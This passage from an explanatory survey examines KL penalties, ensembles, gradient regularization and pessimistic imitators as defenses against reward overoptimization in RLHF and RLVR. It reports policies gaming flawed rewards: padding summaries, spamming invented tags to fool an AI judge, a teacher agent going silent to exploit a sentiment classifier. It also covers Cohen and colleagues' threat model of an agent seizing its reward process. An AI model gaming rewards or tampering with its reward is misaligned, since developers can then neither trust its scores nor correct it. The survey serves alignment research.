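A penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while with a large enough β it leveled off, so an unmonitored run won't keep drifting from the reference policy indefinitely. But choosing β is then as hard as choosing when to stop, since both require some idea of where true reward peaks.

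Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend heavily on their training settings. They also noticed that PPO's limit on step size, which indirectly slows the growth of KL, seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why. The finding comes from one pair of model sizes, so it is some evidence, but not conclusive.

KL was also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N sampling, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A KL limit that suits one method may be far too tight or too loose for the other.

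DPO and similar methods build the penalty into the training loss, but they still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods with GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward. The same curve in √KL fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting the loss for response length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate, but did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

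The OpenAI formula suggests that collecting fresh comparisons would reduce overoptimization. Suppose training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances of the rounds sum to d, gold reward ends up b·d·log k higher than with a single round, or about 1.4·b·d higher with four rounds. Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it, and expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

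### How much distance the data can support

The best distance should also depend on the number of comparisons, and the OpenAI experiments gave no clean formula for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the true rewards of different responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, the developer has M comparisons, and any given response has a probability p of being a possible answer to a given prompt. No policy can then beat the reference policy's average true reward by more than

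σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from KL is the Gaussian ceiling described earlier. Data also sets a limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. About 2pM of those suit the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about responses outside the comparisons. Once KL passes roughly log(pM), increasing it further can't help and may well hurt.

More data therefore increases the allowed distance from the reference policy only slowly. If pM is 1,000, the data term is 7.6 nats. With ten times as many comparisons it is 9.9 nats, which raises the ceiling on true reward by only 14%. For a Gaussian proxy reward, the best penalized policy has a KL of σ²/(2β²), where σ is now the standard deviation of the proxy reward, so a developer would have to lower β by about 12% by hand to use the extra distance.

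To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded each proxy's highest gold reward across values of N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Reweighting the samples by exp(U/β), which imitates the best policy under a KL penalty, gave nearly the same fits.

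The experiment shows strongly diminishing returns, but it can't determine the exact formula. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and it fitted slightly better than the square root of log M when about a third of the labels were flipped at random. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They trained no policy, so the result is only weak evidence of where PPO would end up.

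### Ensembles with and without the penalty

Coste and colleagues repeated the OpenAI experiment with open models and added ensembles of five reward models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion and the main proxies 44 million. In some runs they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, because people often disagree about which response is better. They compared a single reward model with the ensemble's mean, its minimum, and its mean lowered according to the variance among its models' scores.

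In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by as much as 70 to 75% with noisy ones. Overoptimization did not appear when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or discounting for variance, but it did appear with the plain mean when labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the ensemble minimum and the variance discount reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward, and this result held when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. A single reward model with noisy labels needed β = 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably.

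This fits the earlier point that the penalty can limit the effect of errors that every ensemble member shares. A small β may have been enough here because the ensemble had already reduced most of the errors its members didn't share.

How much of the gain comes from caution, and how much simply from averaging five noisy estimates? Coste and colleagues also reported how often each ensemble's final responses beat those from a single reward model, by gold score, and these figures help to separate the two. All come from runs with noisy labels:

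| Method and size of reward model | Ensemble mean | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-N, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With the large reward models, averaging accounts for nearly all of the gain in best-of-N sampling. The discount matters more under PPO, though the PPO figures vary by about three points depending on which single model the ensemble is compared with.

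With noisy labels, the variance across the ensemble's reward estimates grew about 2.5-fold during PPO training on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance discount. The policy trained on the mean was moving toward responses that some members overrated, and the discount mostly prevented this. An ensemble of four members did about as well as one of five, and clearly better than one of three.

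Validation loss did not reliably predict overoptimization. Among the five reward models trained with different seeds, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss could therefore have given a developer a worse model to optimize against.

### Human comparisons and more varied ensembles

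Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained reward models for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts on people's comparisons rather than a gold model's. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles drawn from the five pretraining runs described earlier.

A policy was trained to convergence at each of several values of β and scored with a larger reward model. The table gives the scores for a dialogue assistant, with the ensemble's rewards averaged. The small reward models had 220 million parameters and the large ones 3 billion.

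| β | Small, single | Small, fine-tuning seeds | Small, pretraining seeds | Large, single | Large, fine-tuning seeds | Large, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 0.01 | not run | not run | not run | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

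With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model hardly matters, because the policy can't move far enough from the reference policy to exploit any of them. As β falls, the single small reward model fails first and the small ensemble with different pretraining fails last. The penalty clearly reduces overoptimization here, since raising β from 0.025 to 0.1 with the single small model turns a bad policy into a decent one.

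Comparing each reward at its own best β is fairer. For small reward models, the best score rises from 1.43 with a single model to 1.50 with an ensemble whose members differ in fine-tuning seed and 1.75 with one whose members differ in pretraining seed. For large models, the corresponding scores are 2.32, 2.56 and 2.65. Both large ensembles did best at the smallest β tried, so the table may understate their best scores. A single large reward model, at 2.32, scored well above every small ensemble, but it has about three times as many parameters as five small models combined.

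Combining an ensemble's scores cautiously added little. When Eisenstein and colleagues used large reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, the summaries picked by a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of models with different pretraining reached 90.0% using the mean score, 89.5% using the mean minus the standard deviation, and 88.3% using the minimum. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum can do worse because it discards all but the lowest score. The small reward models gained slightly from the cautious methods, perhaps because their scores differed more.

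The advantage of varied pretraining suggests that an ensemble catches fewer reward errors when its members have more in common. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads on one shared network.

One measurement supports the conservative reading of the KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues checked how similarly different reward models ranked the policy's responses during training. Agreement fell as training went on, and it fell most when the penalty's weight, β, was small. So, on average, reward models disagreed more as the policy moved away from the reference. A distance penalty can stand in for uncertainty only if this relation holds, and an average can't show whether it holds for any particular kind of response.

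### Errors that survived both protections

Some reward hacking persisted even when training combined a KL penalty with an ensemble from different pretraining runs. The habit of answering in lists, described earlier, appeared at β = 0.05, a moderate setting in the table above. Eisenstein and colleagues found similar behavior in summaries of Reddit posts. At β = 0.01, the summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the post. Labelers' preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, so training had amplified a weak tendency in the data.

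When the researchers rewarded factual consistency instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers. Such summaries contain few mistakes because they say very little. Every reward model scored them highly, and the ensembles brought only small improvements on this task.

To explain why Coste and colleagues saw overoptimization disappear, Eisenstein and colleagues point to their own use of human comparisons instead of synthetic labels. They also trained each policy to convergence, whereas a run that stops earlier may never reach the point where true reward falls. The gold model may also have shared some of its proxies' biases. If a gold model overrates long answers, it will score a drift toward long answers as an improvement.

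Eisenstein and colleagues' own evaluation showed signs of this problem. The large reward model that scored the policies was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones. When they instead used PaLM-2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the responses, they found more reward hacking. The scores in the table are therefore probably too high, especially at low β.

### Steep rewards and a moving reference

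The penalty and the ensembles both leave the way a policy learns unchanged. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) change it in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that reward hacking often occurs at a steep peak in the proxy reward, where a response scores very well although others with nearly the same meaning score badly. For example, an AI judge might give full marks to a wrong answer because of odd formatting. If true reward changes gradually between similar responses, a steep peak in the proxy must be an error.

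They turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's inaccuracy. Suppose that similar responses differ in true reward by at most m, and that a fraction P of the pairs a policy produces are similar but differ in proxy reward by more than some larger amount K. The proxy's average loss in predicting preferences then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2·(s(K) − s(m))²·P,

where s is the Bradley-Terry function that turns a score difference into a probability. With m = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. For comparison, guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69.

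Gradient regularization replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on steepness. The gradient is the direction in which changing the network's weights would raise average reward fastest, and its length measures how fast. Training maximizes average proxy reward minus a multiple of the gradient's squared length. To estimate how that length changes, the program computes the gradient, takes a tiny step along it, and computes it again. This makes each update slower, but in one set of runs updates took 0.15 seconds while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the added time was minor.

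In the table, the AlpacaFarm rows give the share of a chat policy's answers that beat a reference answer. The GSM8K rows give accuracy on grade-school math, where the reward for correctness came from either a rule or a small AI judge that was given the right answer.

| Task and size of policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
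| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped wherever the reward came from a model. It helped most in the last row, where a policy trained without a penalty ended with almost no correct answers. In the run with the smaller policy, Ackermann and colleagues saw the policy trained this way fill its answers with brackets and invented tags that the judge wrongly rewarded. Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in every row.

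The size of that advantage is less certain. For the 1.5-billion-parameter chat policy, the researchers repeated the whole pipeline three times, and the average win rates were 30.4% for the KL penalty and 32.6% for gradient regularization. For the math tasks, they reused β and the weight on the gradient term from the chat experiments without tuning them. A β of 0.05 may have been too large for a rule that is seldom wrong. In a side experiment on summaries, gradient regularization reached at most 58.4%, below the 62.2% that the KL penalty reached in the main summary runs, though the settings may have differed.

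Gradient regularization comes closer than a KL penalty to responding to signs of error in the reward, but it depends on the smoothness assumption. The researchers concede that in math, a single digit can separate a right answer from a wrong one. Their proof is also limited to policies that choose from a continuous range of actions rather than from words. And the method offers no defense against an error that changes the reward gradually across a wide range of outputs. For example, a reward model that adds a little reward for each extra sentence might have no steep peak, so the method could fail to stop summaries from growing longer, as the ensembles did.

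Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets, an existing technique that keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference policy with the current policy every few hundred steps. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(U/β), so k rounds lead to the same best policy as one round with weight β/k. For the three summaries, two rounds at β = 1 would give the policy for β = 0.5, and true reward would fall from 1.48 to 0.87.

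In practice, resets did much better than that. On the summary task, with a gold model as judge, they raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 62.2% to 78.1%. A policy nearly three times as large had a lower win rate with a fixed reference. Resets also helped two of the other three policies and made no real difference to the third. A fixed reference with a smaller β reached a similar proxy reward but a much lower gold reward. Lowering β step by step to match the theory in each round recovered only part of the gain.

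Ackermann and colleagues explain this by how training proceeds after each reset. Proxy reward climbs quickly and then levels off. If training continues past that point, the gradient shrinks and the proxy becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses, so the next round starts where the reward is more reliable. They measured all three changes in one run, which supports the explanation, though the changes could have a common cause.

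The results with resets are hard to reconcile with the idea that gold reward depends only on distance from the starting policy, as it did in the OpenAI runs. Two policies with similar proxy rewards, both trained under a KL penalty, ended with very different gold rewards. The penalized objective does not explain that difference, because it describes only the policy at the end of training.

### Gold models and the choice of β

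A gold model is also a network that makes errors. Gao and colleagues show the responses that best-of-N sampling chose for a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The gold model gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48 and gave a higher score, 0.55, to an answer chosen at N = 30,000 about how potholes let in water and damage vehicles. Coste and colleagues include a sample answer from a policy trained with the variance discount that places Seattle's main airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly a dozen miles south.

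Averaging over many prompts smooths out isolated mistakes like these, but not systematic ones. Gao and colleagues name systematic mistakes as the main limitation of their work. Their experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They also expect their curves to fail for a model that can deliberately manipulate its reward model. None of their models could do this, and their largest policy had 6 billion parameters.

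In the AlpacaFarm runs, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training comparisons and judged the final answers. A high win rate therefore shows that a policy learned what GPT-4.1 Nano favors without exploiting the reward model trained on those comparisons, but it doesn't show that people would agree with GPT-4.1 Nano's judgments.

Comparisons between methods also depend on β, whose effect varies with the scale of the reward. If a discount for uncertainty halves the spread of the scores, the same β makes the KL penalty twice as large relative to them. An ensemble may then look safer than a single reward model partly because its policy stayed closer to the reference. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting reward against KL, and their ensembles still performed better.

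Ackermann and colleagues also tuned the two methods unevenly. For the smaller chat policies, they tried five values of β and three weights for gradient regularization, but for the largest policy they tried only two values of β and one weight. In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues used the β that gave each method the best final performance, as measured by the gold model. This compares the methods fairly at their best, but a developer has no gold model and would have to choose β without one.

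## Whether the reference policy can be trusted as the anchor

Every defense of the KL penalty assumes that the reference policy's likely behavior is acceptable. For a language model, the reference policy is a network's imitation of the people who wrote the training text. Those people are the trusted agents, and a developer may trust them only to avoid certain bad outcomes.

In situations its training data doesn't cover, a reference policy trained to imitate people can assign probability to actions those people would never take, which makes the penalty too weak. It can also be overconfident in a poor guess, which makes the penalty too strong. Neither failure depends on how the developer learned the reward.

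### A small distance from the imitation

Let τ be the trusted agent's policy. A developer can train the reference so that KL(τ‖π_ref) is small, and then penalize KL(π‖π_ref). But safety depends on KL(π‖τ), and *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that KL(π‖τ) can be infinite even when the other two are tiny.

Suppose the trusted agent τ never takes some action and its imitation π_ref takes it 1% of the time. KL(τ‖π_ref) is then only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent by this measure. But a trained policy identical to the imitation has zero KL from the imitation and infinite KL from the agent. With a KL of 1.6 nats from the imitation, a policy could take the action half the time.

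The cause is the direction of the divergence used in training. Training a network to predict text penalizes it heavily for giving a low probability to something people wrote, but only slightly for spreading some probability over things they never write.

In the example of the three summaries, suppose the writers of the training summaries never produced anything like the broken one, and the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.001 only because there were too few data to rule it out. At β = 0.5, the best policy has a true reward of 0.87. If the developer could instead penalize distance from the writers' own distribution of summaries, the policy would never produce the broken summary, and true reward would be 1.76 even with the same faulty reward model.

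### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues argue that more data would not solve this, because in novel situations even an ideal learner has to assign some probability to behavior the trusted agent would never show. They study Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method that no computer can run exactly. It gives every program that might be generating the agent's actions a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. It then averages the programs' predictions, with more weight on programs that have predicted well so far.

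Their main theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, let U be the utility function the policy maximizes, and let h be the history so far. For any target v below the highest achievable utility, some policy expects more than v once E occurs, and its distance from the imitator satisfies

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v·π_ref(h)) + d bits,

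where d is a small constant. (The paper prints a slightly looser bound than its proof gives.) The KL here covers all of the policy's later actions together, and the limit doesn't grow with their number.

In the proof, Δ stands for the right side of the bound. Every program in the mixture has a twin that copies it until E happens and then switches to a near-optimal policy for U. The twin needs at most Δ extra bits, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two make identical predictions before E, so earlier data cannot change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the twins together therefore have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator then gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it, so the logarithm of the density ratio is at most Δ bits.

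If Δ were 30 bits, the KL would be at most 20.8 nats. At β = 0.1, the policy would incur a one-time penalty of at most about 2 points, while the extra reward could keep accumulating for as long as it runs. But 30 bits is only an illustration. Program length depends on the programming language, and describing a real event and utility function might take thousands of bits. We could then no longer conclude from the theorem that such a policy fits within the few tens of nats typical of RLHF.

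The size of the dataset affects the bound only through E. As the history grows, more of the simple events have already occurred, so the simplest new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events such as "the step number is now T", because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. But the proof doesn't limit how long the agent must wait, and the simplest new event might lie far beyond the agent's lifetime. Their practical analogy to self-driving cars is stronger. Developers have enormous datasets and still keep encountering road conditions that none of the data contain.

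The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal utility is bad. Cohen and colleagues consider a very capable agent that could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. They argue that the KL penalty for doing this might be small, even if no human in the data would ever do it.

They show that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that gain probability are those optimal for the flawed utility, even if the reference perfectly copies the trusted agent. A finite KL at least ensures that actions with zero probability under the reference still have zero probability. For these reasons, they don't conclude that KL is a bad distance.

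### The silent teacher

To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model without instruction training, generated the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 from a small sentiment classifier, with higher rewards for positive replies. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

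The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token, as in standard RLHF, but couldn't find a workable weight. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so prevented the agent from learning at all. They switched to a hard limit on the total KL of each conversation, which they raised gradually during training from zero to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

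With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, and empty turns are short, so many fit into 256 tokens. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A limit of 10 nats was too low for it to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all 10 to move toward the same pattern.

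Most of the KL went into the first few turns. After several silences in a row, Mixtral predicts more silence, so staying silent adds almost no KL. When the researchers doubled the conversation's length and kept the limit on total KL fixed, empty turns were about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with a limit of 20, although the average KL per token had halved. They advise developers to watch total KL instead of KL per token.

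GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that training had changed less:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against the 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

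The penalty may have failed because the reference was a poor imitation of people. A KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence, so they infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data.

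That inference is plausible, but Cohen and colleagues didn't measure it. Web text includes blank forms and broken transcripts, so runs of empty turns may be more common there than among real teachers. Mixtral would then be imitating its data accurately, and the mistake would be trusting the data. The experiment shows that a one-time increase in KL divergence can produce a lasting change in behavior. It doesn't test the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing policies have low KL divergence from the reference policy because they are simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They also used only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

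### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy they propose comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper also keeps a posterior over models of the trusted agent, but instead of averaging the models, it ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least κ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns it. If the kept models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the trusted agent to act.

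Here is an example with three models and κ = 0.05, which keeps all three:

| Action | Model 1, weight 0.6 | Model 2, weight 0.3 | Model 3, weight 0.1 | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 20% | 59% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 60% | 6% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | | 60% |

Suppose model 1 is correct, so the trusted agent never takes action C. A policy that always takes C has a KL divergence of only 2.8 nats from the Bayesian average, but its divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite.

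The guarantee takes one line. As long as the true model is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted agent does, and therefore

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖τ).

Any limit on the left side also limits the right. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability that the true model is never dropped is at least 1 − κ/w, where w is that model's prior weight. A developer has to choose κ well below w without knowing w. In the example, κ = 0.2 would drop model 3, and the guarantee would fail if model 3 were the true one. It also fails if no model in the class is exactly right, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that any computational model of a real person will be somewhat wrong.

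Even with a perfect anchor, a KL penalty can let behavior that is very rare in people become common in the policy. If people did something once in a billion times, a policy with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from them could do it 25% of the time. A limit of 100 on chi-squared divergence, which allows a KL of up to 4.6 nats, would hold the same behavior to about 0.03%.

This remedy may leave the policy with no action it can safely take. If every action gets zero probability from at least one model, the pessimistic imitator gives them all zero probability, and every policy is infinitely far from it. Cohen and colleagues would let the policy decline to act and give interrupted runs a utility of zero, so that it acts whenever the KL limit allows. They also accept that staying close to human behavior may hold back an agent that could do better than people.

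The imitator's requests for help become rare, because the sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities over unlimited time has a finite expected value. The proven limit on that value is far too large to be useful, but the imitator did much better in a toy example. It learned to choose restaurant features for a travel agency's three clients, with about half a million candidate models of the employee it was imitating. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client left. The theorem's limit for this example is around 10^50 if the models start with equal weights.

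Text is harder because small disagreements compound. If the kept models leave 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator has a 0.7% chance of finishing a 500-token answer without asking for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test their proposal on a language model because they had no practical way to approximate it. An ensemble might stand in for the kept models, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

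Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related method that works with existing models. It draws a candidate answer from one of k models at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R failed attempts, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and nobody needs to know which models those are. With s = 1 and one attempt, the method reproduces the last column of the table above and abstains 60% of the time. Five attempts reduce abstention to 8% but raise the limit on risk fivefold. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, which would make abstention common.

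An agent can ask for help and still become capable. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that transfers what it learns between similar situations. They prove that the number of requests it makes to a mentor and its total shortfall in reward both grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are permanent. This weakens the objection that an agent of this kind would depend on people forever, though it doesn't make the pessimistic imitator practical.

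### References that are too confident

The opposite failure appears in robotics, where researchers often fit a reference policy to a few expert demonstrations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) examines reference policies in which a neural network outputs a mean action and a variance for each situation. In situations the expert never visited, the variance shrank toward zero when it should have grown. Training fits the network only to the demonstrations, so nothing controls its output elsewhere.

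For a one-dimensional action, if the trained policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ and the reference has μ₀ and σ₀,

KL = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

The penalty's pull on an action a is proportional to (a − μ₀)/σ₀². Take a policy with σ = 0.1 whose mean is 0.5 away from the reference's:

| Reference's standard deviation | KL in nats | Pull at the policy's mean action, per unit of β |
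|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,297 | 5,000 |

The KL penalty pulls the policy hardest toward the reference's action where that action is a guess. Rudner and colleagues confirmed this by fixing a reference's mean and changing only its variance. Smaller variances made the KL and the gradients explode, and the policy's returns stalled or collapsed.

They replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on the distance to the nearest data. With a single demonstration, a standard choice of similarity function and a prior variance of 1, the variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²). This is 0 at the demonstration, 0.22 at r = 0.5 and 0.98 at r = 2. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the expert's actions near the data and weakens farther away.

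On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, a policy trained with the Gaussian process reference reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, a quarter of what the previous best method needed. The most informative test compared references that differed only in how they estimated variance. They shared the same mean actions, which opened the door about 80% of the time by themselves. Training reached nearly 100% success with the Gaussian process, but never passed 20% with neural-network estimates, including ensembles and dropout. The neural-network references already had a minimum variance, so setting a minimum isn't enough to prevent this failure.

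With 15,000 data points, a round of training took 46.5 seconds with the method and 12 without it. The method also needs a useful measure of similarity between situations, which is easier to define for joint angles than for text.

### Uncertainty about the demonstrator and about the reward

When it is unclear what the expert would do, the Gaussian process spreads its probability more widely, which weakens the penalty, whereas the pessimistic imitator lowers its probabilities, which strengthens the penalty. Weakening the penalty made sense in Rudner and colleagues' simulators because they rewarded real success, so exploring was worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues assume that the highest rewards come from errors, which justifies a stronger penalty. Uncertainty about the expert is therefore not enough to choose between the two responses, because the choice depends on how far the reward can be trusted.

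An ordinary KL penalty doesn't represent uncertainty about what people would write or about how good it would be. A reference probability of 0.001 might mean that people write a particular summary once in a thousand times, or that the model can't tell whether they ever would. More human text would distinguish these cases, but it wouldn't show how good the summary is. Labelers could settle that with a thousand comparisons without showing whether people would write it. Even if the summary turned out to be excellent, the pessimistic imitator would still forbid it as long as one of the models it retained gave it zero probability. Resetting the reference during training, as Ackermann and colleagues did, adds no information about either question and lets the anchor drift away from the people it imitates.

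Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, relax a language model's KL penalty where the reference is uncertain. They multiply the penalty at each token by a power of the reference's certainty, which is highest when the reference puts all its probability on one token. They first trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers. A few tokens decided whether an answer was right, and the reference's certainty was unusually low at those tokens. The weighted penalty clearly outperformed the standard one, under which the model often slipped back toward its original mistakes. The reward in this task was exact, but with a flawed reward the same change would free the policy where the reference offers the least guidance. Vassoyan and colleagues also note that their measure misses overconfidence, the fault Rudner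 and colleagues found.

Other methods apply the pessimistic imitator's caution to something besides the demonstrator's actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst among plausible models of the world and its rewards, and asks a mentor for help. The agent could do better than the mentor because it doesn't have to copy them, although the paper argues this only informally. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same caution to predictions of harm. Its method finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and blocks an action if the harm predicted by that theory is too high. With enough independent observations, and if the true theory had some prior probability, this prediction is at least as high as the true risk. The method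 allows unfamiliar actions that are safe under every plausible theory, but it needs data about harm, which a record of human behavior may not contain.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* describes an experiment that comes close to separating trust in the reward from closeness to the reference. With an ordinary reward model, PPO produced a much better policy with a KL penalty than without one. With a reward model trained to be pessimistic, PPO did better without the penalty, and the policy performed well despite a large KL from the reference. In that experiment, the penalty seems to have compensated for a reward model that wasn't pessimistic enough, and staying near the reference seems to have had little value in itself. That might change with an agent capable enough to find errors that the pessimistic training missed.

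## What the penalty does when the reward is a pass-or-fail check

Developers train many reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier gives a response a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. For a math problem, the verifier compares the final answer with a known solution, and for a coding problem it runs tests. When no simple rule can check the answer, another language model may judge it.

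With a pass-or-fail check, the proxy reward U is 0 or 1. If the true reward V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward error is never larger than 1. Its exponential moment is then finite at every β, so the theorems about heavy-tailed errors don't apply. But an error of 1 is as large as the maximum reward, so if the verifier accepts at least one wrong answer to each problem, a policy can earn that maximum without solving any of them.

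### Mistakes that verifiers make

A simple rule can reject correct answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model may solve a math problem but format the answer in a way the rule doesn't recognize. Wrong answers can also pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit.

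A neural-network verifier can fail more dramatically. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes math training with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that had done well in static tests. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged from those of GPT-4o, which was used as a proxy for the truth. Most of the wrong answers it accepted were single symbols or gibberish, and training eventually collapsed. The rewards from a rule-based verifier stayed close to GPT-4o's.

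### Training recipes with and without the penalty

RLVR recipes often use GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO originally included a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that GRPO adds this penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

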